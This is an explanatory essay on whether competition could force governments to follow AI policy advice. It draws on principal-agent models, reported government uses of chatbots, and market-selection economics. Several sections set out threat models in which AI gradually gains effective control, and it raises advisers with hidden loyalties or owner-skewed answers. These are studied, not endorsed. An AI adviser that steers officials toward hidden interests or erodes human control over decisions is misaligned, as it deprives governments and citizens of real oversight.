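# Could competition force governments to follow AI policy advice?

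## What would it mean for a government to be forced to follow AI advice?

AI policy advice is any forecast, analysis or recommendation that a government gets from an AI system before making a decision. Governments have always taken advice from people such as civil servants, generals and economists, and have usually been free to ignore it. Some writers on AI argue that this freedom may not last. They say that once AI systems give better policy advice than officials can, governments that reject it will lose elections, investment or wars to rivals that accept it. Governments would then be forced to follow the advice because refusing it would do them too much harm, even though no law required them to follow it.

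To test whether competition could force governments to follow AI advice, we first need to define "forced" and "follow". A minister can follow advice in several ways, most of which involve no force.

### Advice, deference and override

Deferring to an adviser means adopting a recommendation because the adviser gave it, rather than because one has checked the reasons. Suppose an AI system recommends that a transport minister cancel a planned rail line. She reads the cost figures, has her department check them, and cancels the line because they are sound. She has taken advice without deferring. She would have deferred if she had cancelled the line because the system is usually right about railways. The decision is the same in both cases, so an outsider cannot detect deference by counting how often ministers do what AI systems recommend.

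An override is a decision by an official that departs from the AI's recommendation. Officials may override out of vanity, party loyalty or habit, or because they have information the system lacks. For example, its passenger forecast might leave out a housing estate that the council approved last month. Selective override means overriding only when there is reason to think the AI is wrong. The distinction matters because competition could punish governments that override carelessly and still reward those that override well.

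It also matters what the advice is about. "The line will carry 4,000 passengers a day" is a forecast, "Buses would move the same people for a third of the money" is advice on means, and "Cheap commuting matters more than the marsh the track would cross" is advice on ends. Forecasts are the easiest to grade, because one can count the passengers once the line opens. Advice on means is harder, because if the line is built, nobody can see how the buses would have done. Advice on ends can't be graded by results, because no later event will show that the marsh mattered less.

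The case for deferring is strongest for forecasts and weakest for goals, but real recommendations usually combine the two. A recommendation to cancel the line contains a forecast, a comparison of costs and a judgement about how much the marsh matters. A minister who accepts it has deferred on all three, perhaps without noticing the judgement about the marsh.

### Formal and real authority

The minister in this example has the legal right to decide throughout, but she may not actually be the one deciding. Economists have standard terms for this difference. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. The paper is mostly about companies, but it notes in passing that a country's president really controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

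Their model has a principal (here, the minister) and an agent who works for her. They face several possible projects that look identical at the start, at least one of which would be very bad for her. Each can spend effort finding out what the projects would yield. The principal succeeds with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*. If the principal gets her favourite project, she gains *B*. If the agent gets his favourite, she gains α*B* on average, where α measures how closely his interests match hers and is above 0 and at most 1.

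If the principal has learned the payoffs, she picks her own favourite and overrules the agent where they differ. If she has learned nothing and the agent is informed, she accepts his proposal, because a guess of her own might land on the very bad project. Her expected payoff is therefore

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*),

where *g*(*E*) is what her own investigation costs her. The agent decides in practice whenever he is informed and she is not, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. She could reverse him every time. She doesn't, because she has no grounds for doing so.

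In the model, the principal keeps investigating until the cost of a little more certainty equals (1 − α*e*)*B*. To illustrate, if the adviser is informed half the time and α is 0.6, this expression equals 0.7*B*, and checking the advice is well worthwhile. If the adviser is informed 95% of the time and α is 0.9, it falls to 0.145*B*. The better and more trustworthy the adviser, the less worthwhile it is to check the advice, so the principal loses real authority even though she is behaving sensibly.

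Aghion and Tirole list other conditions that have the same effect, including overload and urgency, which would be familiar in any ministry. An overloaded principal ends up endorsing projects she would have rejected had she studied them. Company directors who don't look into the annual report until they are asked to approve it usually have to do so.

The model does not apply perfectly to AI. Its agent is a person, and α falls below 1 because that person has career interests and perks to protect. An AI adviser has no career, but its recommendations can still lean towards what its maker or owner wants, or towards a badly specified goal. The principal in the model also has a strategic reason not to intervene, because an agent who expects to be overruled puts in less effort. That reason presumably does not apply to software, so the only remaining reason for holding back is the effort of checking.

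Formal authority still has some value to a principal who knows nothing. In one variant, the agent can supply evidence that she can verify, and she refuses to approve any project until he has shown that it is not the harmful one. A minister can do the same with an AI system if her staff can check its evidence.

In the basic model, a principal defers because she is uninformed. The argument about competition requires a stronger case, in which a minister has studied the issue and disagrees with the advice, but follows it anyway because of what would happen to her government if she did not.

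### Five degrees of deference

It helps to follow one decision through every degree. Imagine a finance minister who has to set next year's budget deficit.

1. The government does not consult AI. The minister talks to treasury economists and party colleagues and settles on 3% of national income.
2. The government consults AI. A system recommends 2.4%, and the figure reaches the minister in a memo alongside two others. She chooses 3%, and nobody asks her why.
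3. The AI's recommendation stands unless the minister gives reasons. The figure of 2.4% goes into the draft budget automatically. She can change it, but she has to publish a written explanation.
4. The minister can override only at serious cost. Lenders know the recommended figure, and so does the opposition. When she departs from it, the government pays more to borrow and she spends the spring defending the gap. In a deep recession she does it anyway.
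5. The minister never overrides. She signs whatever figure arrives. The statute still provides that "the minister shall determine" the deficit.

Advice is "compulsory in effect" when it is legally optional but so damaging to refuse that no government in office refuses for long. Advice becomes compulsory in this sense within the fourth degree, and a variant that Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation shows roughly where. In this variant, the agent goes ahead without asking, and the principal can stop the project afterwards but loses an amount *c* by doing so. The stakes are sometimes low and sometimes high, and *c* lies between the two, so she steps in only when the stakes are high. Aghion and Tirole's political example is impeachment, by which a legislature can take authority back from a president at some loss to itself.

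A government in that position has lost some freedom to act, but it still makes its own decisions where it cares most, as the finance minister does in her recession year. Advice becomes compulsory in effect when a government would always lose more by overriding it than it could gain, even when the stakes are high. The minister could still legally refuse, but every government that weighs the losses against the gains will comply, and one that doesn't will soon lose office. The minister then keeps her formal authority but has lost real control.

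A government can reach the fifth degree without any pressure, since its ministers may be overloaded, agree with the advice, or suffer from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. A record of perfect compliance is therefore weak evidence of compulsion, and the fate of the governments that refused is better evidence. Because the claim includes the words "for long", it is compatible with an occasional refusal, especially if the government that refused soon lost power. A government that repeatedly overrides good advice on important matters, and keeps winning elections and borrowing cheaply, would count against it.

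### How governments use AI advice in late 2026

Most of the publicly recorded use is at the second degree. Some of it is drafting and background reading. *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (Han, 2026) reports that Senator Tommy Tuberville of Alabama consults ChatGPT on long drives to learn about Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurance programmes. Staff of Representative Anna Paulina Luna left text by Anthropic's model Claude in a summary attached to a defence bill amendment. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, drew criticism for publishing an answer from Google's Gemini in a legal dispute. President Donald Trump told reporters in September 2026, "I use AI. Yes, I do," but declined to explain how.

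*How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a TIME report that Trump spent hours in December 2025 asking questions of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, with Musk in the Oval Office. He asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an official who was present, Grok answered that many would probably celebrate. Trump ordered the capture the following month, and there were celebrations. Officials said he came away thinking Grok was ingenious.

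This is weaker evidence of deference than it may look. The account of the conversation comes from a single unnamed official. By this account, Trump asked for a forecast and Grok made no recommendation for him to follow or override. He was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats. No evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation, according to The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026). Trump's reaction may be more telling. One fairly safe forecast that came true seems to have raised his opinion of Grok considerably, and a habit of deferring could start that way.

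In October, House Judiciary Democrats (2026) published a letter to Trump in which Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia insisted that the White House preserve its prompts and the chatbots' answers as presidential records. The letter is partisan, but two of its points bear on real authority. The first is that Musk has had Grok adjusted when he disliked its answers. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, α for a privately owned adviser depends partly on the owner. The second concerns a military intelligence report from earlier in 2026, which alleged that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces were preparing to intercept the ship when officials discovered that the report's author had relied on a chatbot that had misidentified the cargo. Nobody at the top had knowingly consulted AI. The chatbot's answer had reached them as an ordinary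 briefing, so they could hardly take its source into account.

The United Arab Emirates has openly given AI a formal advisory role. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, said that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the Cabinet from January 2026 (The National, *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*, 2025). In April 2026 he added AI to the name of the ministerial council that reviews policies and legislation from federal bodies and sends recommendations to the Cabinet (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council to AI and Development Council*).

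A system called the Cabinet AI Advisor followed in September. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, its 32 specialised AI advisers analyse the policies and laws that come before the Cabinet, assess their financial, economic, social and environmental impact, and make recommendations. The advisers forecast effects and recommend ways to reach goals that others set, since they relate each proposal to "the UAE's national priorities" and draw on an approved set of sources. Whoever approves those sources also has some real authority.

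At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved a system in which the AI advisers help it issue decisions, to keep work going and make them faster. This could move towards the third degree if a draft decision stands whenever no minister objects. The Dubai Media Office mentions "a governed framework" but does not explain the rule. In September, the Executive Council of Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, similarly held its first meeting with an agentic AI platform, which can carry out multi-step tasks by itself. The tools "shaped discussion" of public programmes, according to The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026).

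There is less public evidence on how governments use AI to write rules. *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government*, an article in the newsletter Middle East AI News, describes a "regulatory intelligence" system that the UAE approved in April 2025 to speed up law-making by as much as 70%. That figure is a target for speed and does not measure the quality of the laws or how often officials reject the system's proposals.

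Following AI policy advice is different from automating individual cases. Software that decides whether an applicant qualifies for housing benefit applies a rule that a legislature or ministry has already made, while policy advice concerns what the rule should be. Officials can defer to case-handling software just as blindly, and applicants may suffer for it, but a government that automated every benefit claim would still be deciding what the benefit should be. The UAE has a single programme for agentic AI that covers both government decision-making and the delivery of public services, according to the Dubai Media Office, and the Cabinet's advisers are part of it.

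No government appears to be bound to follow AI policy advice yet, either by law or because refusing would ruin it. The UAE calls its system advisory, and the official descriptions mention no duty for ministers to accept its recommendations and no penalty for refusing them. The American politicians consult chatbots when they choose to. This judgement rests on what governments and reporters have made public, and leaders who won't discuss their use of AI won't announce that they have stopped overruling it.

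Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a president is in control or merely endorses a machine's conclusion. When a journalist asked the AI researcher Joanna Bryson how to tell the difference, she replied that this is a problem with any powerful person, and that what counts is a surrounding network able to hold the power to account (Bryson 2026, *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*). She advised checking whatever sources a chatbot names. For harder questions, she tries several independent models, preferably from different countries. A leader who worked that way would still be at the second degree, however much AI she used.

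## How does the argument run, and who has made it?

No government has to follow AI advice today, so the argument that competition will force governments to follow it is a prediction. Most writers who make it do so in a few paragraphs. It is easier to test as six separate premises:

1. AI systems give better policy advice than officials' own judgement.
2. The difference shows in outcomes, such as economic growth, deaths in a pandemic or battles won.
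3. Some of a government's rivals follow the advice.
4. Governments with worse outcomes lose office, capital or security.
5. Officials cannot tell which recommendations to reject.
6. Governments cannot agree to refrain from following the advice.

If all six are true, a government that overrides the advice does worse than its rivals and suffers for it. It can't avoid this by choosing its overrides more carefully or by negotiating, so in effect it has to follow the advice.

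Premise 2 is more demanding than it looks, because AI advice could be better without being better enough to make a government that ignores it lose an election. If following the advice added 0.2 percentage points a year to a country's growth, the gain over a decade would be about 2% of national income. That is worth having, but one ordinary recession would keep voters from noticing it.

The "rivals" also differ from contest to contest. A prime minister competes with the opposition party for office, with other countries for investment, and with the enemy in war. A treaty between governments would therefore do little for a prime minister whose opponent at home promises to do whatever the AI recommends, and the political parties would need a separate agreement.

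Premise 5 does not follow from premise 1. Suppose an AI system makes 100 recommendations, of which 95 are right, and a minister overrides three. Two of her overrides correct mistakes and one spoils a good recommendation, so her government gets 96 decisions right. She can be a far worse judge of policy than the system and still improve on it, as long as she has some idea of where it goes wrong. If she had picked the three at random, her government would have got about 92 right. The argument therefore works only if officials have no way of telling good recommendations from bad ones.

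Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, compared policy advice to chess at a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI CEO reveals dramatic cost reductions at Federal Reserve conference*. Humans working with a chess program at first did better than the program alone, but the programs improved until human help no longer made them better. Altman asked what would happen if a president could do no better than follow a future ChatGPT's recommendation "but can't really understand it either". Policy may never reach that point, because a minister often knows things that nobody has told the system, whereas both sides in chess can see the whole board.

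### Removal, imitation and anticipation

Competition could produce deference in three ways, and they don't need the same facts.

Removal means that governments that override the advice lose power and are replaced by governments that defer to it more. Nobody has to understand why this happens, and the losers may blame bad luck. Removal relies most heavily on the premises being true. The advice must actually be better, rivals must actually be following it, and the gap in results must be large enough to decide who stays in power. The new governments must also defer more than the old ones, which the six premises do not guarantee. Voters who remove a government after a recession may elect one that trusts AI even less.

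Imitation means that governments copy whoever is doing well. For example, a finance ministry might see a neighbouring country grow faster after handing its budget forecasting to an AI system, and buy the same system. This requires some government to go first and others to be able to see its results. Premise 4 matters less, because a minister may copy a success out of ambition, without any threat to her job. The advice doesn't strictly have to be better either, since the ministry may copy the neighbour's AI system even if the faster growth came from an offshore gas discovery.

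Anticipation means that governments defer because they expect to lose if they don't. A government only has to believe that the advice is better, that its rivals are about to follow it and that falling behind would be disastrous, even if all of these beliefs are false. Leaders already reason this way about building AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and warns that rapid AI progress could make states unsure of the balance of power and afraid that rivals will overtake them. Such fear could lead a government to use AI in its decisions well before anyone has shown that it helps.

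The argument is also harder to test if governments defer to AI advice because they expect competitive pressure. If every government defers in advance, outsiders can't see what happens to one that refuses, so they can't tell whether the threat was real.

Premises 5 and 6 matter to all three. If officials can spot bad recommendations, governments that override only those will survive and others will copy them. If rivals can make an agreement that holds, they can eliminate the pressure.

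### The warnings

An early version of the argument comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the American mathematician turned terrorist whose mail bombs killed three people. In his 1995 manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, he suggested that people would let machines make more and more decisions because those decisions brought better results. People would not deliberately hand over power, and machines would not seize it. Eventually society would become too complex for humans to run, and they would have "no practical choice but to accept all of the machines' decisions".

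Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted the passage at length in a 2000 *Wired* essay, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but admitted he saw some merit in the reasoning. Researchers still cite the passage. Yampolskiy (2020) reprints it in *On Controllability of AI*, which argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI.

Kaczynski's passage relies on premise 1 and a strong form of premise 5, but it doesn't involve competition. In it, people drift into dependence because the machines' decisions work, and a single world government could drift in the same way. In remarks reported by News From The States, Altman similarly worried that society could "veer in a sort of strange direction" without anyone being malevolent. He thought that living the way an AI tells us to would feel dangerous even if its advice were better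 than any human therapist's. On both accounts, people could still stop relying on AI if they noticed in time and were willing to accept worse decisions.

Competition takes away that option. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, started the blog Planned Obsolescence with the journalist Kelsey Piper in 2023. In *What we're doing here*, Cotra introduces the blog as an attempt to think ahead to an "obsolescence regime", a future in which AI makes all the most important decisions. In that future, people who insist on deciding without AI can't keep up with those who rely on it, whether they are running a company or fighting a war. In *Is it time for a pause?*, Cotra and Piper call for stopping before that point, when the next model would be powerful enough "to obsolete humans entirely".

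*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how the change could happen step by step, under the heading "Erosion of Control". Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. In their account, company managers who won't let AI guide their decisions fall behind those who will. Once AI-run operations set the pace, a company needs more AI just to keep up, and the AI's work expands from drafting emails to supervising departments and supply chains. Meanwhile people lose the skills they would need to take back control, and switching the systems off becomes as disruptive as shutting down a power grid. Governments face the same problem in defence, because an army without AI would be outmatched. Each step looks sensible at the time, but together they leave the AI systems in effective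 control.

This is a forecast, and the paper gives no example of a company or an army that failed because it kept humans in charge. It also needs more support for extending the argument from companies to governments, since governments, unlike companies, don't usually close when they lose money for long enough. Still, the paper's recommendations show how strong the pressure can feel. Hendrycks and colleagues want humans to keep meaningful control over military command, but also tell states that careful integration of AI into command is "increasingly essential" to military strength.

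Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, applies the argument directly to politics. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. He lists political parties alongside companies and countries as competitors who will give up more and more control to AI "because they cannot afford not to". He sees mild cases already, such as students who use AI for their assignments because their classmates do, and artists who use it because others would undercut them. He imagines a chief executive whose competitors have AI aides, and a commander facing an enemy with AI-assisted command. In both cases, their own AI systems will give consistently good advice as well as take orders, and Aguirre asks when the human's job will shrink to clicking "yes, go ahead".

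He also gives the strongest version of premise 5. He thinks it is disingenuous to call a recommendation "advice" when the adviser is far more powerful than the person it advises, because she can't properly understand the basis for the decision. Even if the system explains itself, she can't be sure that it wouldn't have produced an equally convincing case for doing something else. A minister in this position could read all the reasoning and still be deferring, because her reading would not be a real check.

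These writers disagree about premise 6. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary halt to AI development, because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it and neither side could verify that the other had stopped. Aguirre accepts that no country will stop alone while others race, but he thinks governments could reach an agreement once they saw the race as suicidal, as the United States and the Soviet Union came to see nuclear war. He proposes that they cap the computing power used for AI, which he considers enforceable because only a few companies make the specialised chips. The halt and the cap would both limit how powerful AI is built. A promise not to defer to it would be harder to police, because outsiders can't see whether a minister deferred to the AI's advice or agreed with it.

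### Carl Shulman's optimistic version

Carl Shulman, a researcher known for detailed scenarios of life with advanced AI, expects much the same pressure on governments and mostly welcomes it. He explained his view in a podcast interview, *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI (Part 2)* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.

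His main example is the COVID-19 pandemic. He imagines how it might have gone with AI advisers that everyone had good reason to trust. In the transcript from 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation behind the podcast, he puts the damage at more than $10 trillion. Given the yearly chance of such a pandemic, he thinks governments should have been spending tens of billions of dollars a year on prevention, perhaps $100 billion, and that an AI adviser would have told them so. With better surveillance, doctors might have identified the new virus when the first patients reached hospitals in Wuhan.

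The local officials there may have had reasons to keep bad news from their superiors. Shulman argues that AI advice protects the people who follow it. An official who raises a false alarm on her own judgement risks her career, but if a trusted system recommended raising it, she can point to the recommendation. National leaders would also have had their own forecasts of how much an uncontrolled outbreak would hurt the ruling party.

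He tells a similar story about the United States. Its public health agency, the CDC, botched its own COVID test and kept others from using theirs. Shulman imagines an adviser that forecasts how the delay will damage the president's chances of re-election and recommends overruling the agency. It would also have found each hold-up in the vaccine trials, including a committee that went home for the weekend instead of deciding three days sooner. And it would have supported spending at least ten times as much on Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid for mass production of vaccines before trials had finished. Some European governments haggled over vaccine prices, and by Shulman's estimate they lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved.

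This version of premise 4 relies on politicians' ambition and doesn't require them to be wise or public-spirited. They want to be re-elected, and they want an adviser that works for them. Shulman expects leaders to get systems that their allies have built or checked, and he notes that some leaders whose advice fails them may not stay in power.

Fear of blame gives politicians another reason to comply. Shulman imagines a publicly available system called HonestGPT. If everyone knows what it recommends, a politician who goes against it will "look much worse to the voters" when things go wrong. Today a minister who underfunds vaccines can say that the experts disagreed and that she made a reasonable call. If the public had a best estimate it trusted, the same decision would look more like malpractice. Shulman compares this with journalism, where a reporter can get away with selecting facts misleadingly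 but rarely with inventing a source, because others can easily check whether the source is real.

This version of the argument doesn't need premise 3. Voters don't have to see a rival government follow the advice and do better, because they can compare the minister's decisions with the published recommendation. It could work in a country with no serious competitors if voters paid attention, and Shulman thinks even a small bloc of swing voters might be enough.

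It could also punish good overrides. Suppose a minister has private information that makes her 60% sure that a recommendation is wrong. If she overrides it and is mistaken, she loses her job. If she follows it and it fails, she can blame the system and has only a 10% chance of losing her job. Her overall chance of losing her job is therefore 40% if she overrides and 6% if she follows, so she follows advice that she believes is probably wrong. The protection from blame that would have helped the officials in Wuhan would make policy worse in this case.

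Shulman's host, Rob Wiblin, raised other objections. Some social questions may be unanswerable without experiments, however clever the adviser. People may distrust a system even if it has an excellent record. Political parties also compete for power, so an opposition party could ask its own AI how to delay a vaccine until after the election. Shulman replied that some people already forecast social and political questions better than others, so there must be something to learn, and that leaders could use good advice without first convincing the public. He thought that most voters and activists would find such sabotage appalling, and that it works mainly because the public blames the wrong people. He added that AI could make it easier to identify who was responsible.

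### Better government or lost control?

Shulman and the pessimists reach different conclusions, but they all expect AI advice to become better than human judgement and expect people who ignore it to be at a disadvantage. Shulman also shares part of premise 6. He opposed a voluntary pause in AI development because it would shift influence to the companies and countries that didn't join, though he was more open to a binding agreement among all the great powers.

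They disagree about premise 5, specifically about whether officials can check the adviser when they can't check the advice. Shulman calls the ability to trust that an AI is honest a "potentially absolutely critical linchpin". He says a government would be right to doubt ChatGPT if it recommended a regulation that happened to favour OpenAI. He suggests that political opponents could each train or audit their own system. Agreement between the systems would then be some evidence that the advice was sound, like agreement between scientists of different religions about the age of the dinosaurs. Researchers could also look for rules of argument that stop a powerful system from deceiving a weaker judge. Such rules would address Aguirre's worry about equally convincing cases for opposite decisions, but finding them is still a research problem. Shulman also conceded in 2024 that a buyer would find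 it very hard to be sure that an AI system had no hidden loyalties.

Even if the checks worked, Shulman's leaders would still be deferring to AI advice. He accepts this because they would still choose the goal. A president who wants re-election, for example, would be told by the system how to win it. The pessimists doubt that choosing the goal is enough. In another 80,000 Hours interview, the computer scientist David Duvenaud describes how people could lose power, starting with their jobs, even if AI systems faithfully follow the goals they are given. Leaders can also lose to rivals because of the goals they choose, not only because of how they pursue them. A government that protects a marsh instead of building a railway for cheap commuting may have excellent advice on how to do so and still lose to an opponent who promises the railway.

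Shulman's case for better government also depends on what leaders have to do to stay in power. Where voters reward good results, a selfish leader has reason to want the truth. But in Shulman's own example of Iran, if the ruling clerics saw that some AI systems weakened people's faith and others strengthened it, they might choose the ones that strengthened it, use them themselves and compete to show their loyalty. That competition would then reward leaders for following worse advice about the world.

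He still thinks it more likely than not that things will turn out well, with AI bringing people much closer to agreement on factual questions. He worries most about an early period when one country or company is far ahead. Those behind will lack the skill to test the leader's systems, and the leader may refuse to hand them over for inspection because they are its main bargaining advantage. A government that is behind could then face strong pressure to follow an adviser before it can check whose interests that adviser serves.

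## When does competition eliminate those who ignore better advice?

Removal is the harshest of the three ways competition could produce deference. It applies market selection, the older idea from economics that competition removes actors who decide badly, whether or not anyone understands why. Economists have argued about this idea since 1950, mostly as it applies to companies and investors. They have found that it holds in some markets and fails in others, and that even where it holds, removal can take a very long time.

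### Survival without understanding

The economist Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that competition can select profitable companies even when managers can't know in advance which choice will earn the most. Companies that happen to make a profit survive and those that lose money disappear, whatever their reasons for acting as they did. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon everyone still moving is on that road, and an onlooker might think they had planned well. If the petrol moves to another road, different travellers can move again without anyone having chosen a new road.

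Alchian's version of the argument is too weak to show that competition would force governments to follow AI advice. A company only has to beat its competitors: "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf." If no government follows the advice, none falls behind the others by ignoring it.

Survivors may also just be lucky. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the two players are even again after the first toss. After ten years, a hundred or so pairs would still be playing. Similarly, if a party has ignored its experts for decades and stayed in office, its survival proves little until we know how many other parties tried the same thing.

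Milton Friedman made a stronger claim in a passage from a 1953 essay, which *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) quotes at length. He argued that businesses prosper and expand if they act like well-informed profit maximisers, even if they do so out of habit or by chance. Other businesses lose resources and can survive only if outsiders keep supplying more. He concluded that economists may treat companies as if they all maximised their returns. The argument about AI advice relies on a claim close to Friedman's, because it predicts that governments will end up doing what the best available adviser recommends.

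Sidney Winter examined Friedman's reasoning in a Yale dissertation, published as *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). He built simple models of an industry and, as he recalled in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016), found that Friedman's conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. The later debate has centred on growth, entry and changing conditions, all of which matter for governments.

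Competition eliminates badly run companies only if well-run ones grow. If the owner of an excellent shop is content with one shop, her badly run rivals keep their customers. The problem is extreme for countries, since a well-governed country can't normally take over its neighbour's territory by budgeting better.

Some of the companies entering the market must also decide well. Blume and Easley (2007) point out in *Market Competition and Selection* that selection can only work on behaviour that somebody tries. If new companies are as badly run as the ones that fail, the industry never improves.

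A subtler difficulty is that conditions change. Winter and his co-author Richard Nelson noticed that the most profitable way of running a company may depend on the state of the market. Blume and Easley worked out the consequences in a model where companies can grow only by reinvesting their earnings. Profit maximisers win in this model, but their growth changes prices, which changes which companies are most profitable. The economy can cycle without ever settling down. The value of AI advice could change in a similar way. Advice to attract foreign laboratories with a tax break may be excellent for one country but poor once thirty finance ministries have received it.

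Maximising profit and surviving can even conflict. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, model a company with uncertain earnings whose owner can reinvest them or pay them out. An owner who wants the highest expected payouts will let the company's capital grow to a certain level and withdraw everything above it, because further growth doesn't justify delaying the payouts. The capital never rises above that level, so a run of losses eventually bankrupts the company. A more cautious owner, who withdraws less than the company earns on average, has some chance of staying in business forever. If enough kinds of company enter the market, practically all the long-run survivors are companies that did not maximise profit.

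For governments, this means the best advice for citizens may differ from the best advice for staying in office. A minister who always uses her political support for the most valuable reform available may have none left when a recession comes. Competition would favour an adviser that told her to hold some back.

### The survival index

The clearest results concern investors. *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) showed that among equally patient investors, those who predict accurately end up the most prosperous. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extended the result to a broad class of economies with complete markets, where investors can buy or sell a claim on every possible future event.

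Each investor in such an economy has a survival index:

survival index = ln(β) − *D*

Here β is her discount factor, which measures patience. An investor with a β of 0.95 gives next year's consumption 95% of the weight she gives this year's. *D* is the relative entropy of her beliefs from the truth, a measure of how wrong she is. For an event with true probability *p* to which she assigns probability *q*,

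*D* = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

*D* is zero if she is exactly right and rises as *q* moves away from *p*. Anyone whose index is below the highest in the market eventually loses her whole share of the wealth, whatever her attitude to risk.

This happens because investors who disagree trade with each other. Each gives up wealth in the futures she thinks unlikely in exchange for more in the futures she thinks likely. Over a long enough run, the investor with accurate beliefs buys the others' claims to wealth in the future that actually occurs.

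Suppose an event, say a recession, has a probability of 0.6 each time. A follower accepts an AI system's forecast of 0.6, while an overrider insists on 0.5. They start with equal wealth, are equally patient, and split their bets between "recession" and "no recession" in proportion to their beliefs. When the recession comes, the follower's wealth relative to the overrider's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. When it doesn't, the ratio is multiplied by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. On average, the logarithm of the ratio rises at each decision by

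0.6 ln(1.2) + 0.4 ln(0.8) ≈ 0.020,

which is the overrider's *D*. For the follower to go from half of their combined wealth to 99% of it, the logarithm has to rise from zero to ln(99), or about 4.6. At 0.020 a time, this takes about 228 decisions. The table gives the same sum for a slightly mistaken and a badly mistaken overrider, assuming 250 working days a year.

| Overrider's forecast (truth: 0.6) | Average drift per decision | Decisions until 99 to 1 | One decision a year | One decision every working day |
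|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.005 | 902 | 902 years | 3.6 years |
| 0.50 | 0.020 | 228 | 228 years | 11 months |
| 0.40 | 0.081 | 57 | 57 years | under 3 months |

Halving the error makes the process take about four times as long. An AI adviser that is only slightly better than officials would therefore give its followers a very small advantage, and chance would hide it for a long time. After ten decisions, the overrider who says 0.5 is still the richer of the two 37% of the time. If those decisions were annual budgets, an observer would learn very little from a decade of results about whether it was right to trust the AI.

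Patience can reverse the outcome. If the overrider has a discount factor of 0.97 and the follower 0.95, with one decision a year, the overrider's index is ln(0.97) − 0.020, or about −0.0506, and the follower's is ln(0.95), or about −0.0513. The overrider survives despite being wrong every time, because she saves more, and the follower gradually loses everything. A country that forecasts badly but invests a lot might likewise stay ahead of a better-advised neighbour that spends what it earns.

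Patience can make up for overriding better advice only when an investor makes such decisions rarely. If both investors made 250 of them a year, the overrider's mistakes would lower her index by about 5 points annually, while her patience would still add only 0.02.

The index also doesn't include whether an investor follows advice. Suppose the overrider sometimes knows something the system doesn't, and in those cases she correctly gives a probability of 0.7 while the AI says 0.6. She then gains about 0.022 on the follower each time, slightly more than she loses by saying 0.5 when the system's 0.6 is correct. If about half of her overrides are well informed, she breaks even, and if more are, the market selects against the follower. The theory therefore supports selective override whenever officials can tell the cases apart fairly well. Blume and Easley explain in their review that it also favours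 investors who learn the truth from experience over those who never do, so an overrider who tracked her results and adjusted would be in much less danger of elimination.

### Survivors with the wrong beliefs

Blume and Easley show that this conclusion can fail without complete markets. Suppose some investors are foolishly optimistic about a company and bid up its share price. Accurate investors see that the shares are overpriced, but they may have no contract that lets them bet directly against the optimists. They may reasonably decide to consume more now and save less. The optimists keep saving, and over time the accurate investors disappear.

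Governments are much further from complete markets than investors are. Two finance ministers who disagree about the risk of recession don't bet their treasuries against each other. The one who is wrong sets a worse budget, but the money she wastes doesn't go to the one who was right. The investor result is so strong because of that kind of transfer. Without it, the minister who is wrong only performs worse, and something else, such as an election, would have to turn that into a loss of power.

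The economist Bradford De Long and colleagues found another way that people with mistaken beliefs can survive competition. They studied noise traders, who trade on mistaken beliefs as if they had real information. In a 1990 paper, they showed that noise traders can earn higher average returns than accurate traders, because their mistakes lead them to take more risk, and riskier investments return more on average. High average returns don't guarantee survival, since one bad year can wipe out a trader who takes big risks. But in a 1991 paper, they argued that overconfident traders could still come to dominate a market. Blume and Easley object that prices in the 1991 model are set outside it, so the traders aren't really trading with each other. If they were, overconfident traders would move prices, and accurate traders might profit at their expense.

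The objection works well for financial markets but less well for governments. When an overconfident government bets heavily on one industry, no rival with a more accurate view takes the other side of the bet and profits if it fails. Some of these bets will pay off, and the countries that made them may look like the best governed in the world.

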